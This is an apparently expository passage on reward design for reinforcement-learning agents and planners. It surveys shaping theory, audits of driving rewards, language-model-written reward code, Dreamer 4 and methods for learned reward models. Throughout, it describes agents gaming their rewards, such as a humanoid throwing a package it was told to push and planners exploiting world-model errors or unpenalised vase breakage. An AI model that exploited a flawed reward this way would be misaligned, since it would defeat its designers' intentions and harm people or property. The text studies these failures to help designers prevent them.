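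Ng and colleagues also proved a converse. Any added reward that does not have this form can make a worse policy optimal in some environment, so a designer who knows nothing about how the environment behaves can safely add only rewards of this form. Course slides from Brown University (2024) explain this using cycles. Without discounting, the shaping rewards around any closed loop must sum to zero, or the agent may gain reward by going around it. The course notes *Reward Shaping* credit Porteus with a similar result in 1975. *Invariance in Policy Optimisation and Partial Identifiability in Reward Learning* (2022) goes beyond added rewards and characterises every change to a reward function that preserves the optimal policies.

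The theorem permits any potential, but a good one has to come from knowledge of the task. The ideal potential is the optimal value function, because the best action in every state then has a shaped value of 0 and every worse action has a negative value. A designer who knew that function would not need learning, so in practice the designer aims for a rough estimate of it. In one of Ng and colleagues' grid worlds, each move went in the intended direction with probability 0.8 and otherwise in a random one. They estimated the steps remaining as the distance to the goal divided by 0.8, and used minus that number as the potential. In another grid, where the agent had to visit four flags in order and then the goal, they based the potential on how many of these five targets the agent had reached.

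The effect of shaping on a planner depends on whether the planner has a value function. If it adds up shaped rewards over $H$ steps and then adds a value function for the shaped task, the potential of the last state cancels. Every plan's score changes by $-\Phi(s_0)$, so the ranking stays the same. Without a value function, the potential of the last state remains in the score and acts as a crude value function. Before shaping, the robot that looks 3 steps ahead scored both routes at −3. After three steps, it is 1 step from the door on the short route and 3 steps away on the long one, so the shaped scores are 0 and −2, which differ by the correct amount.

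In *Potential-Based Shaping and Q-Value Initialization are Equivalent*, Wiewiora (2003) proved a similar result for agents that learn values from experience. An agent that receives shaping rewards makes the same updates as one that receives none but starts with the potential as its initial values. In both cases the potential is a first guess about the future. A learner corrects a bad guess through experience, but a short-sighted planner without a value function keeps acting on it. A robot that plans this way, using the straight-line distance to the customer as its potential, could park against the wall nearest to the customer and stay there. The theorem does not prevent this, because the plans the robot compares end in different states.

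### Checking rewards for self-driving cars

Knox and colleagues devised eight checks that a designer can make on a reward function, most of them without training an agent. They applied the checks to 19 publications on reinforcement learning for autonomous driving and examined ten of these in detail, usually with help from the original researchers. A reward function that fails any of the first four checks has a fault, while failing any of the other four is a warning sign.

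| Check | What the designer asks | Result for the driving papers |
|---|---|---|
| Unsafe shaping | Does a term reward a way of driving instead of an outcome, without a safety guarantee? | 13 of 19 shaped their rewards, and 2 more arguably did |
| Preference order | When people agree that one trip is better, does it have the higher return? | 7 of 9 preferred a crash to staying parked |
| Risk tolerance | At what crash rate does driving score the same as staying parked? | The other 2 of the 9 accepted far too many crashes |
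| Loopholes | Does the trained agent have a bad habit that the reward encourages? | One case, a racing car that stuck to the centre of the track |
| Missing attributes | Does an outcome that people care about have no term? | No count |
| Redundant attributes | Do two terms measure the same outcome? | No count |
| Trial and error | Did the designers tune the reward to improve the agent's performance? | All 8 whose designers described their process |
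| Incomplete description | Does the paper omit the reward function, discount factor, end conditions or step length? | 9 of 10 |

Of the ten papers that the team examined in detail, eight used shaped rewards. None of the eight separated the shaping from the true reward or discussed whether the shaping was safe, and only two acknowledged using it. The shaping terms often encouraged sensible habits, such as staying in lane, but a penalty for changing lanes also discourages a car from moving away from an erratic pedestrian.

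For the preference check, the team compared two trips. In one, the car drives well until it crashes halfway to its destination. In the other, it never leaves its parking space. The reward function published with CARLA, a widely used driving simulator, shows how the crash can win:

$$r = \Delta d + \frac{\Delta v}{20} - \frac{\Delta c}{50{,}000} - 2\,(\Delta s + \Delta o).$$

Here $\Delta d$ is progress in metres, $\Delta v$ is the change in speed in km/h, and $\Delta c$ is the change in collision damage on a scale from 0 to 1. The terms $\Delta s$ and $\Delta o$ measure how far the car has moved onto the sidewalk and into the other lane. On a 1 km route, a car that reaches 60 km/h and crashes halfway earns 500 for distance and 3 for speed. It loses 2 for leaving its lane and 0.00002 for the maximum collision damage, so its return is about 501. The parked car scores 0, and a successful trip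 scores 1,003.

A penalty of just over 501 would put the crash below staying parked, but it would not make the car safe. The risk check finds the crash rate at which driving and staying parked have equal expected returns. Of the two reward functions that passed the preference check, one broke even at about one crash per kilometre and the other at one per 0.11 km. Even under the stricter one, a car could match the expected return of staying parked while crashing 2,000 times as often as the team's estimate for drunk American drivers aged 16 and 17, which works out at roughly one crash per 2,000 km. For the CARLA reward function to break even at that rate, with 1,003 points for each successful kilometre, the crash penalty would have to be about 2 million points.

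All these returns are estimates, because the team had to assume route lengths and speeds where the papers gave none. One of the seven failures also came from a racing game, where real-world safety standards don't apply. But the CARLA result would hold even if the assumptions changed a lot, since distance counts for hundreds of points and damage for almost nothing.

Designers kept crash penalties low because an untrained car crashes often, and a heavy penalty can teach it never to move. Knox and colleagues answer that a designer can instead start from a better policy, or keep the full penalty in the true reward and use temporary shaping to phase it in during training.

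### Tuning by trial and error

Practitioners normally write reward functions by trial and error. They write one, train an agent, look at the result, adjust the numbers and repeat. *The Perils of Trial-and-Error Reward Design* (Booth, Knox and colleagues, 2023) surveyed 24 practitioners and found that 92% had used this method for their most recent reward function. Trial and error risks producing numbers that suit the learning algorithm rather than the task.

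Booth and colleagues tested this on a small grid with food in one corner and water in another. At each step the agent becomes thirsty with probability 0.1, and it can eat only when it is at the food and not thirsty. Its true score is the number of steps, out of 200, on which it is not hungry. A reward function for this task consists of four numbers, one for each combination of hungry or not and thirsty or not.

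The team trained agents with 5,196 such reward functions and ranked the functions by the true score the agents achieved. Then they changed one setting of the learning algorithm and ranked the functions again. The two rankings were nearly unrelated. Their correlation was 0.07 when the discount factor went from 0.99 to 0.8 and 0.11 when the learning rate changed, on a scale where 1 means the same order and 0 means no relation.

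Changing the algorithm had a similar effect. Across 107 reward functions and four algorithms, the correlations ranged from −0.08 to 0.25. One reward function reached a total true score of 232,055 with the DDQN algorithm and 107 with A2C. The team had picked this pair for its large gap, and picking a pair that way exaggerates the gap, so they repeated the runs 30 times. The average for DDQN was then between about 95,000 and 183,000, and the average for A2C was at most about 59,000.

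The team also gave 30 people an hour to build the best agent they could for the same task. All had training in reinforcement learning, and they ranged from advanced undergraduates to a postdoctoral researcher. They chose the reward function, the algorithm and its settings. The true score would have worked as a reward with any of the available algorithms, but 97% of the participants added shaping. When food and water were at opposite corners, 16 of the 30 final reward functions were invalid, meaning that the best policy under each one had a lower true score than the best possible policy.

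The usual cause was judging each state separately. One participant reasoned that being neither hungry nor thirsty was best and being both was worst, and assigned 1 to the first, 0.3 to being only hungry, −0.35 to being only thirsty, and −1 to being both. The best policy under this reward function is to drink forever, even though the ranking sounds reasonable. An agent that stays at the water and keeps drinking collects 0.3 at nearly every step. If it heads for food nine steps away, it has only a 39% chance of arriving before it becomes thirsty, and once thirsty it receives −1 per step as it walks back to the water. In all, 83% of the participants judged states separately, while 30% mentioned that rewards accumulate.

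The finding about invalid rewards applies directly to agents that plan, because the team found the best policy under each reward function with value iteration, which computes it from the known transition probabilities. A planner with a perfect world model and unlimited time would therefore also stay at the water. Some of the invalid reward functions failed only when food and water were far apart. Booth and colleagues see this as support for inverse reward design, which treats a written reward as evidence of what the designer wants.

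The study's evidence on overfitting is less direct for model-based agents, since all four algorithms were model-free. The study also defined overfitting loosely. It counted a participant as having overfitted if any reward function they had tried and rejected did much better than their final choice with at least one of three standard algorithms, even if they had never used that algorithm. By this measure, 15 of 22 participants overfitted. The large experiments don't depend on this definition, although they cover only one small task.

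Booth and colleagues recommend writing two reward functions, one to define the task and one to help a particular algorithm learn. The designer can then tune the second freely and judge the results by the first.

### Formulas, latent states and goal images

The four numbers in the grid task refer to hunger and thirst, which the program records exactly. The CARLA formula likewise uses distance and damage from the simulator. A planner that works in a learned latent space has no such quantities, so the designer has to recover them or write a reward function that doesn't use them.

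One way to apply a handwritten formula to a latent state is to train a second network, a decoder, to estimate the quantities the formula uses, such as the positions of the parcel and the vase. Another is to train a classifier to predict whether a state counts as a success, but this requires labelled examples and means that part of the reward is learned. Both methods introduce errors that the planner can exploit. For example, if the decoder estimates that the parcel is at the door whenever the predicted image is blurred, a plan that leads to a blurred image can score as well as one that delivers the parcel.

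A designer can also supply a picture of the finished task instead of describing it. V-JEPA 2, a world model that Meta released in 2025, works this way on robot arms. Meta trained it first on more than a million hours of internet video and then on about 62 hours of robot recordings, with no reward labels. Like Fast LeWorldModel, it scores plans by their predicted distance from an encoded goal image, and it replans after every action. For pick-and-place tasks, the researchers also supplied images of intermediate stages, such as the arm holding the object, which is a form of shaping.

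A goal image is quick to produce but gives the designer little control. Suppose the robot's owner photographs the customer at the door with the parcel. The vase stands in the corridor, outside the picture, so breaking it does not change the score. If the picture included the vase, it would also include the curtains and the light from the window, and the encoder, not the owner, would determine how much each counts. The image also doesn't show how long the robot took, so a slow route that ends in the same scene scores as well as a fast one. The predicted distance can also be misleading, as it was in the experiments by Tian and colleagues.

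### Reward code written by language models

Since 2023, researchers have also used language models for the trial and error of writing reward functions. Eureka, by Ma and colleagues (2023), gives a language model a description of the task and prompts it to write several reward functions as code. The system trains an agent with each one, keeps the best, and returns statistics on the parts of the reward to the language model, which writes the next batch. On standard movement and manipulation tasks, its rewards matched or beat those written by human experts.

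Eureka revises its code from numbers alone, so it cannot tell apart two behaviours that score the same. In *Reward Design Agent for Reinforcement Learning*, Lee, Subramanian and colleagues (2026) give the example of a simulated humanoid told to walk to a package, stand behind it, keep contact and push it to a target. The agent Eureka trained threw the package to the target instead.

They define the problem as finding the reward function $R^*$ whose trained agent best follows an instruction $I$:

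$$R^{*} \in \arg\max_{R}\; S\big(L(E,R),\, I\big).$$

$L(E,R)$ is the policy that a learning algorithm produces in environment $E$ with reward function $R$, and $S$ measures how well the policy's behaviour fits the instruction. The designer's intention enters through $S$, so how well the system reflects that intention depends on how it computes the score.

The Reward Design Agent uses a model that can interpret both images and text. It splits the instruction into subtasks and writes several candidate reward functions, each a weighted sum with a term for every subtask. After training an agent with each candidate, it examines recordings of the agent's behaviour, scores every subtask from 0 to 1 and describes what went wrong. It keeps the candidate with the highest average score and uses the descriptions to revise the subtasks and the code. The experiments ran five rounds, with four or eight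 candidates in each.

On the package task, an early agent pushed the box to the target by leaning its torso against it. The system scored hand contact at 0.5 and reported that the agent was not using both hands. It then rewrote the code to multiply the reward for moving the box by a measure of contact with both hands. Unlike with a weighted sum, the agent could no longer make up for missing contact by pushing harder. Over the five rounds, the rating for following the instruction rose from 0.30 to 0.68, although the agent had been getting the box to its target almost from the start.

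Lee and colleagues compared the systems on 12 tabletop tasks for a robot arm and 4 whole-body tasks for a humanoid. "Alignment" in the table is a rating of how closely the behaviour follows the instruction, and "success" is the share of attempts that reach the goal.

| | Reward Design Agent | Eureka | Human-written |
|---|---|---|---|
| Tabletop, alignment | 0.95 | 0.87 | 0.68 |
| Tabletop, success | 0.90 | 0.87 | 0.74 |
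| Humanoid, alignment | 0.70 | 0.47 | 0.16 or 0.25 |
| Humanoid, success | 0.42 | 0.52 | 0.05 or 0.08 |

Some entries have two values because the paper's chart and text disagree, but the human-written rewards did worst by either value. On the humanoid tasks, Eureka's agents reached the goal more often but followed the instruction less closely. In a separate test on two tasks, adding the visual analysis to a version of Eureka raised alignment from 0.35 to 0.82, so most of the improvement seems to come from examining the behaviour.

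The alignment ratings need some caution because they come from GPT-4.1, and the system chose its rewards using similar judgements by GPT-5, a later model from the same company. If both models make the same mistakes, the system could select for behaviour that both wrongly rate as aligned. The success rates don't have this problem, and they show no advantage over Eureka on the humanoid tasks.

The Reward Design Agent also automates the process that Booth and colleagues warn about. Lee and colleagues trained every policy with one algorithm, so the rewards may be tuned to it. The subtask terms are bonuses that aren't derived from a potential function, and in a basketball task the reward for catching the ball kept the agent from learning to throw it. Increasing the number of candidates per round from one to eight raised success on the two test tasks from 0.20 to 1.00, but each candidate requires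 a full training run.

The reward code reads contact forces and box speeds directly from the simulator, and the policy runs without that code after training. A planning agent would need the reward function at every decision, so it would have to estimate those forces and speeds from its predicted states.

### Tasks that no step-by-step reward can express

For some tasks, even a better designer or language model could not write a suitable reward. In *On the Expressivity of Markov Reward*, Abel and colleagues (2021) studied reward functions that depend only on the current state and action, as nearly all the ones above do. They considered tasks stated as a set of acceptable policies, a ranking of policies, or a ranking of trajectories, and proved that each kind includes some tasks that no such reward function can express.

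A small example shows why. The robot can go to the customer through the left or the right corridor, which are equally long, and it chooses again on the way back. Its owner doesn't mind which corridor it uses, as long as it returns by the same one. The state records the robot's position but not how it came. Write $r_1$ for the reward from the outward choice and $r_2$ for the reward from the return choice. Then

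$$[r_1(L)+r_2(L)] + [r_1(R)+r_2(R)] = [r_1(L)+r_2(R)] + [r_1(R)+r_2(L)],$$

because both sides contain the same four numbers. The left side adds up the two trips the owner accepts, and the right side the two trips the owner rejects. If each accepted trip had a higher return than each rejected one, the left side would be larger, which is impossible. No choice of weights can solve this.

Abel and colleagues also give efficient algorithms that construct a suitable reward function for a finite environment or determine that none exists. In the corridor example, the designer can solve the problem by recording in the state which corridor the robot used on the way out. A reward for matching it is then easy to write. Booth and colleagues suggest reward machines as an aid for designers. These build in this kind of memory by describing the reward as a small machine that changes state as the task proceeds.

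A planner that scores complete imagined trips could also apply the owner's rule directly by checking whether the two corridors match, but only if the whole trip fits within its planning horizon. For longer trips, the planner relies on a value function, whose Bellman equation assumes that each reward depends only on the current step.

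## Learning the reward from signals the environment gives

A handwritten formula such as CARLA's can supply rewards during training, but it cannot score a planner's latent states directly. So researchers usually record the rewards the agent receives and train a network to predict them.

Each recorded step holds an observation, an action and a reward $r$. The world model encodes the observation as a latent state $z$, and training adjusts the reward model $R_\theta$ to reduce its average squared error,

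$$\mathbb{E}\left[(R_\theta(z) - r)^2\right],$$

while the same recordings teach the world model to predict the next latent state. Then the agent starts from a recorded state, generates the steps that would follow and has the reward model score each one. Researchers call these generated sequences imagined rollouts.

Agents differ in how much they rely on predicted rewards. Lee, Abbeel and Lee (2023) point out in *DreamSmooth* that in DreamerV3, a widely used agent, the value function learns only from predicted rewards, and the policy learns from the value function. TD-MPC trains its value function on recorded rewards and uses predicted ones for planning. A bad reward model does more damage in DreamerV3 because the policy doesn't receive recorded rewards that could correct the model's errors.

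Even a perfect reward model omits whatever people left out of the original reward, such as the delivery robot's term for the vase. Learning the reward also introduces new errors.

### Dreamer 4 in three phases

In *Training Agents Inside of Scalable World Models*, Hafner, Yan and Lillicrap (2025) trained an agent called Dreamer 4 to find diamonds in the video game Minecraft without letting it play the game during training. It learned instead from a fixed set of recordings of 2,541 hours of play by contractors for OpenAI. An experienced human needs about 20 minutes, or some 24,000 mouse and keyboard actions, to get a diamond.

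In the first phase, the team trained a world model on the video without any rewards. The model predicts each new frame, in compressed form, from earlier frames and the player's actions. Most of what it learned came from the video alone. When only 100 hours of the video had recorded actions, the model still achieved 85% or 100%, depending on the measure, of the accuracy gain that comes from having actions for all of it.

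The second phase introduced tasks and rewards. The network now receives a code for one of 20 tasks, such as mining a log or crafting an iron pickaxe. Two small output networks, or heads, use its internal output $h_t$ to predict the player's actions and the reward. The loss for the reward head is

$$-\sum_{n=0}^{L} \ln p_\theta(r_{t+n} \mid h_t),$$

where $r_{t+n}$ is the recorded reward $n$ steps later and $L = 8$. The head assigns a probability to each of many possible reward values instead of putting out a single number, and the loss is small if the recorded rewards had high probability. The policy head has a loss of the same form for actions, so at this stage it imitates the contractors.

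The team took care to keep the tasks from influencing the world model. The heads can use everything in the network, but the frame predictions cannot use the task code. If they could, the model might learn that players who are after a diamond tend to find one, and predict diamonds whatever the agent did. The team also drew half of the training sequences from stretches of play that accomplish a task, but did not train the world model on these because they would have made its predictions too optimistic.

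In the third phase, the policy practises inside the world model. Each rollout starts from a recorded moment, the policy head picks actions, the world model generates the consequences and the reward head scores them. A new value head learns to predict the target

$$R^\lambda_t = r_t + \gamma c_t\left[(1-\lambda)\,v_t + \lambda R^\lambda_{t+1}\right].$$

Here $r_t$ and $v_t$ are the predicted reward and value, $c_t$ is 0 at the end of an episode and 1 otherwise, and $\gamma = 0.997$. All the rewards in the target are predicted rather than taken from the game, and the number $\lambda$ sets how much the target relies on later rewards rather than on the current value estimate.

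Training then adjusts the policy head to make an action more likely if this target exceeds the value estimate and less likely if it falls short, regardless of the size of the difference. If the reward head scores a real success at 0.6 instead of 1, the error may therefore do little harm, but scoring a failure as a success still pushes the policy the wrong way. A further penalty keeps the policy close to a frozen copy of the policy that imitates the contractors, which should also keep it near situations the reward head was trained on.

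### Who labelled the rewards

The recordings already came with annotations of game events. Hafner and colleagues chose 20 kinds of event and used the annotations to give each task a reward that is nonzero only when its event happens, so nobody had to watch and judge the footage. They also wrote the list of 25 subtasks that guides the agent during tests, starting with ten logs and ending with diamonds. Dreamer 4's reward head thus learns to predict a simple designed reward. This is useful because the reward head can also score generated frames, which have no event annotations.

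The team tested the agent in 1,000 hour-long episodes, each in a new world. The table shows the share of episodes in which the agent obtained each item, before and after the third phase.

| Item | Imitation only | After training on predicted rewards |
|---|---|---|
| Stone pickaxe | 89.4% | 90.1% |
| Iron ingot | 27.8% | 39.5% |
| Iron pickaxe | 16.9% | 29.0% |
| Diamond | 0.0% | 0.7% |

Seven diamonds is a small number, but luck is a much less likely explanation for the increase from 169 iron pickaxes to 290. The average time to an iron pickaxe also fell from 17.0 to 13.3 minutes. The two agents differ only in the third phase, so the gains come from practice on predicted rewards.

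Hafner and colleagues chose to learn from recordings partly because it is hard to give real robots rewards as they act. Their method avoids that problem during practice, but it still needs rewards in the recordings, and events in a house are not labelled automatically. They also trained the world model on robot recordings, but in that case they examined only the video it generated.

MuZero (Schrittwieser et al., 2020) plans in Go, chess, shogi and Atari games with a world model that only has to predict the reward, the value and the policy. It doesn't have to predict the screen image, so its latent state can omit anything that doesn't affect those three quantities, much as TD-MPC's can omit the vase. Dreamer 4's world model has to predict the whole image, including the vase, so an engineer could later train a new reward head that penalises breaking the vase. This requires a much larger model,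 which uses much of its capacity on details that are irrelevant to any task.

### Rewards that the model leaves out

Suppose the robot's reward model predicts the delivery reward of 10 one step late. It is wrong by 10 at the delivery step and by 10 again at the next, for a total squared error of 200. A model that never predicts the reward is wrong by 10 only once, for a squared error of 100, so training favours the second model.

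Lee and colleagues propose that reward models often miss sparse rewards because hidden information or randomness makes those rewards hard to predict. In one of their examples, a robot arm pushes a block into a bin and receives a large reward at the moment of first contact, which the camera cannot see. But they also found that DreamerV3's reward model missed most of the rewards in Crafter, a two-dimensional survival game in which nothing is hidden or random.

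The arithmetic is only part of the explanation, because a model can also spread its prediction over several steps. If the delivery is equally likely at any of ten steps, predicting 1 at each of them gives an error of $9^2 + 9 \times 1^2 = 90$. That is only slightly less than the 100 from predicting 0 throughout, so the training signal for finding the reward is weak. DreamerV3's reward model missed the rewards even though its loss isn't squared error. The loss compares probabilities over a range of values, much as Dreamer 4's does.

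Their remedy is to spread each recorded reward over neighbouring steps before training:

$$\tilde r_t = \sum_{i=-L}^{L} f_i\, r_{t+i}, \qquad \sum_{i=-L}^{L} f_i = 1.$$

The change takes one line of code and keeps the total reward the same, because the weights $f_i$ sum to 1. If the robot's reward of 10 is spread out as 2 at each of five steps, predicting all five one step late now gives a total squared error of $2^2 + 2^2 = 8$, less than the $5 \times 2^2 = 20$ from predicting no reward.

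Reward smoothing was tested on four tasks with large, rare rewards: RoboDesk, Hand, Earthmoving and Crafter. In RoboDesk, a robot arm completes three jobs at a desk in a fixed order. In Hand, a robot hand turns a block to one orientation after another, and in Earthmoving, a wheel loader dumps rocks into a truck. Without smoothing, the RoboDesk agent learned the first job and then got stuck, because its reward model did not reliably detect when the second was complete. The loader often dropped its rocks beside the truck. Smoothing over both earlier and later steps improved results substantially on RoboDesk, Hand and Earthmoving, though each method had only three training runs. It also helped TD-MPC on Hand. It made little difference on two standard benchmarks where rewards are easy to predict.

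A larger reward model barely helped. Training more often on sequences with rare rewards helped, but less than smoothing did. It also requires the designer to know which rewards to favour. Dreamer 4 similarly draws half its sequences from successful play.

Crafter is the exception. With smoothing, the reward model detected rewards more reliably for 15 of 19 achievements, yet the agent did worse than plain DreamerV3 when the smoothing used both earlier and later rewards. The way detection was measured partly explains this mismatch. A reward counted as detected if the model predicted at least half the target when the reward was due, and smoothing makes that target smaller. The measure also excludes rewards that the model predicted when none was due.

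Lee and colleagues suspect that these false alarms caused the poor results. Smoothing backwards in time gives the robot part of its delivery reward while it is still approaching the door. The reward model then has to predict whether a delivery will follow, and the agent may collect the predicted reward without making one. To test this, they compared three versions of smoothing in Crafter. Smoothing with only past rewards did best, smoothing with only future rewards did worst, and symmetrical smoothing came between them. They also proved that smoothing with past rewards preserves the optimal policy, by writing it as a form of potential-based shaping. This proof does not apply to smoothing that uses future rewards, because the smoothed reward then depends on what the agent will do next.

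### Accurate predictions of zero

Even an accurate model of a sparse reward can be of little use to a planner. If no candidate plan reaches the goal within the planning horizon, the model correctly predicts zero reward for all of them. The value function should then distinguish between the plans, but early in training it gives them nearly equal values. *SLOPE* (Li, Wang and colleagues, 2026) notes that the planner then effectively keeps a random selection of its candidates.

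SLOPE adds potential-based shaping to the rewards on which it trains the reward model, with the agent's own value estimates as the potential:

$$\Phi(s) = \eta \max_a Q(s,a).$$

The $Q$ in the potential comes from a slowly updated copy of the value network, and $\eta$ scales the shaping term. When the delivery robot is two steps from the customer, its value is 8. With $\eta = 1$ and no discounting, a step forward to a value of 9 earns −1 + 9 − 8 = 0, and a step back to 7 earns −1 + 7 − 8 = −2. The shaped reward gives the reward model a signal to learn from at every step, not only when the robot reaches the door.

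Rare successes can disappear in an average over many failures, so SLOPE also makes its value estimates slightly optimistic. It weights errors by 0.55 when the estimate is too low and by 0.45 when it is too high. More optimism made the results worse. SLOPE also starts from demonstrations, which give the value function some successes to learn from.

The potential cancels for a planner with an exact value function, so any benefit from shaping has to come from making the networks easier to train. Li and colleagues argue that the encoder and the world model learn very little from a reward model with zeros for targets. Their guarantee that shaping preserves the best policies holds only while the potential stays fixed, but their potential changes throughout training.

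The SLOPE paper compares its method with others on 20 simulated manipulation tasks. TD-MPC2, which had no demonstrations, failed on all of them when rewards were sparse. MoDem, which uses demonstrations but fits the original sparse rewards, is a fairer comparison, and SLOPE did better than MoDem on all four sets of tasks. The paper also reports training a real robot arm for about an hour per task, with people intervening when necessary, and then running 20 trials. DEMO³ divides a task into stages defined by hand, and SAC is model-free.

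| Success on the real arm | SLOPE | DEMO³ | MoDem | SAC |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Press a button | 100% | 100% | 65% | 45% |
| Push a cube | 65% | 15% | 15% | 0% |
| Grasp a cube | 65% | 20% | 35% | 0% |

On pushing, that means 13 successes against 3, a difference unlikely to be due to chance. On grasping, 13 successes against MoDem's 7 is weaker evidence. Results fell sharply when Li and colleagues removed the shaping and the optimism, but removing their other changes to training made little difference. Their main comparisons leave out DreamSmooth, so they don't show which of the two remedies works better.

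### States that never occur

The problems so far have come from the reward model's training data, but the world model can also cause problems by producing states that are impossible in reality. *Learning the Reward Function for a Misspecified Model* (Talvitie, 2018) illustrates this with a simple game called Shooter, in which a ship at the bottom of the screen fires at three targets. Each shot gives a reward of −1, a hit gives 10 and a bullseye gives 20. The shape of the explosion shows whether the shot was a hit or a bullseye.

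Talvitie's world model predicts each pixel from a small patch of the previous image. If the patch is too small to include the bullet below a target, the model generates a malformed explosion that never appears in the real game. The recorded data contain no reward for that image, and a reward function that is correct for every real state could still assign it any value. For planning, the best reward is 20, because the same shot in the real game would have hit the bullseye.

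To measure the damage, Talvitie runs the same actions in the real environment and in the model. After $t$ steps, the environment is in state $s$ and the model in state $z$. If $\epsilon$ is the average error in the $T$-step value that the model gives to a course of action, then

$$\epsilon \le \sum_{t=1}^{T} \gamma^{t-1}\, \mathbb{E}\left[\,\big|R(s,a) - \hat R(z,a)\big|\,\right].$$

$R$ is the real reward and $\hat R$ the predicted one. The true and predicted values are both sums of rewards, so their difference can't exceed the sum of the gaps between $R$ and $\hat R$ at each step. This step-by-step comparison requires a deterministic environment and a rollout policy that picks actions without looking at the state, because otherwise the two runs would diverge. For the simple planner that Talvitie analyses, the loss in real return is at most $4/(1-\gamma)$ times $\epsilon$, plus a term for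 the planner's own limits. With $\gamma = 0.9$, that factor is 40.

The bound compares only rewards, so a wrong state adds nothing to it if the predicted reward is right. Suppose the robot's world model generates a customer holding two parcels when the real customer holds one. If the reward model still predicts 10 for the delivery, the plan's score is correct. An earlier type of bound adds the reward error on real states to a penalty for every wrong state, and each penalty is as large as the largest possible reward. Talvitie proves that the new bound is never looser than the version of the older bound that also checks the model on its own generated states.

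This suggests training the reward model on states the world model generates, each paired with the real reward from the same step. Talvitie compared this approach with a reward model trained on real states and with a handwritten rule that checks for the correct explosions. When the world model's patches were too small, planning with the handwritten rule failed because the predicted explosions never had the right shape. The reward model trained on real states also did poorly. Planning with the reward model trained on generated states came close to the performance of planning with a perfect world model, provided the world model had also been trained on its own generated states.

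The experiment uses one small game, and the method needs access to the real environment to run the same actions there. The method also fits the reward model to the errors of one world model, so an engineer who improves the world model has to retrain the reward model. The bound gives some support to models like MuZero because it has no separate term for the accuracy of the states. Talvitie sees it as a justification for two earlier systems that trained their dynamics only to predict rewards, but adds that sequences of rewards may be much harder to learn than sequences of states, especially when rewards are sparse.

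### Repairing the world model instead

A better reward model cannot help if the world model wrongly predicts a state that looks exactly like a real one. When the world model predicts that the robot will roll through the closed glass door, the predicted state is an ordinary one, with the robot beside the customer. Withholding the reward for that state would also lower the score of every valid route to the customer. The error is in the transition, so the world model has to change.

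In *RENEW*, Bhamidipaty, Kochenderfer and Ramamoorthy (2026) propose correcting a model's predictions by showing people two short predicted sequences and asking which is more physically realistic. Most people can see that a robot should not pass through glass, even if they could not demonstrate the task. The wording of the question matters because someone asked which sequence does the task better might choose one in which the robot passes through a glass door.

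The method scores a sequence $\sigma$ by how probable the world model $\hat{\mathcal T}$ considers it, and turns the difference between two scores into a predicted preference:

$$\ell(\sigma) = \sum_t \ln \hat{\mathcal T}(s_{t+1} \mid s_t, a_t), \qquad P(\sigma^0 \succ \sigma^1) = \frac{1}{1 + e^{-(\ell(\sigma^0) - \ell(\sigma^1))}}.$$

Suppose the model gives a probability of 0.6 to rolling through the door and 0.2 to stopping at it. For a single step, the formula reduces to 0.2 / (0.2 + 0.6), so the model predicts a 25% chance that a person will find stopping more realistic. If the person chooses stopping, training raises its probability relative to rolling through.

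Each answer carries little information. To learn small games from scratch, the method needed around a million answers to match or beat learning from 1,000 recorded transitions. RENEW therefore starts from a trained world model and concentrates its questions where several copies of the model disagree. With 1,600 answers, it raised the share of correctly predicted transitions in a 10 × 10 maze from 87.6% to 97.2%, while evenly spread questions raised it to 93.2%. In a 20 × 20 maze, the gain was smaller, from 87.9% to 94.9%, compared with 93.2% for evenly spread questions. In Sokoban, a puzzle about pushing boxes, evenly spread questions made the model slightly worse, while RENEW improved it.

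A program, rather than a person, supplied the answers in these experiments. It could compare each prediction with the true transition, so its answers are more reliable than human ones would be. The maze results also measure only the accuracy of the world model, not whether a planner stops exploiting it. At 97.2% accuracy, the model still gets about one transition in 36 wrong, and a planner can exploit the model if even one of those errors is useful to it.

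### Situations missing from the data

Now suppose that both the world model and the recordings are accurate, and that the environment would subtract 5 from the robot's reward for breaking a vase. If no recorded trip includes a breakage, the reward model has no example of that penalty, even though the robot could have observed it. The most similar examples may be ordinary steps in the corridor, each with a reward of −1. If the reward model also predicts −1 for the step that breaks the vase, it leaves out the penalty, and the short route scores 6 instead of 1.

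None of the remedies above solves this problem. Smoothing spreads rewards that are already in the data. RENEW makes predictions more realistic, but the prediction of the broken vase may already be realistic. Talvitie's method would need a training run in which the vase really breaks. SLOPE could make matters worse. Li and colleagues warn that its optimism may encourage risky behaviour in places the agent has not visited.

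A single breakage in the recordings may not be enough to teach the model the penalty either. If the breakage occurs once in 5,000 steps, failing to predict its penalty adds only 25 / 5,000 = 0.005 to the average squared error. Breakages are even rarer when operators are careful, and Bhamidipaty and colleagues say that data on near-failures in driving is hard to collect. Dreamer 4's 20 rewards all mark successes, so its reward head had no penalties to learn from.

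There is little direct evidence on how often this happens. *Reward Prediction with Factorized World States* found larger prediction errors in unfamiliar domains, which is indirect evidence that it does, but those errors are averaged over new situations and do not measure rare harms separately.

### Predicting the reward without the world

If world models introduce many errors, an agent might do better to predict the reward directly. Lee, Yang and colleagues (2026) argue for this approach in *Predict the Reward, Not the World*, which concerns agents that write machine-learning programs. Such an agent writes many candidate programs, runs them and keeps the best, but a run can take hours. Some recent agents save time by having a language model predict how each program would perform. Lee and colleagues train a "world reward model" that takes the task and two programs and outputs the probability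 that each would score higher, without predicting anything else about the run.

A selector that chooses between two programs by first predicting how they will run provably cannot beat the best direct selector with the same information. Suppose the available information implies an 80% chance that program A beats program B. The best selector always picks A and is right 80% of the time. If an imperfect prediction leads a selector to pick A only 90% of the time, it is right with probability 0.9 × 0.8 + 0.1 × 0.2 = 0.74. A longer prediction adds no evidence, because the selector computes it from information it already had.

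The theorem is about ideal selectors. Lee and colleagues acknowledge that a real network may need the intermediate steps to make good use of its information, so whether to predict the run is an empirical question. They also construct a case in which predicting everything leads to the wrong choice. Each program's log has one entry for success and ten irrelevant ones, and the model must describe all eleven with a single rate. Program A succeeds 80% of the time, and its irrelevant entries are 1 only 10% of the time. For program B, the figures are 30% and 90%. The best-fitting rate for the whole log is about 0.16 for A and 0.85 for B, so the model always picks B, the worse program. The restriction to one rate is artificial, but real logs also contain far more text about progress than about the final score.

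After training on 5,000 pairs of programs whose real scores were known, a model with 9 billion parameters picked the better program in 79.4% of 12,438 held-out pairs, compared with 54.5% before this training and 53% to 62% for general-purpose language models. It picked correctly in 71.5% of the 501 pairs where both programs were new to it. All 26 tasks appeared in the training data, so these figures are weak evidence of how well it would do on new tasks.

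Lee and colleagues also put the model into three existing agents. The average time per task fell by a factor of 4.4 to 7.5. Two agents kept almost the same average score, and the third agent's score rose from 0.527 to 0.607. These averages come from one run on each of ten tasks. A selector that was right on only 56% of pairs lowered the scores of all three agents, so a fast reward prediction helps only if it is accurate enough.

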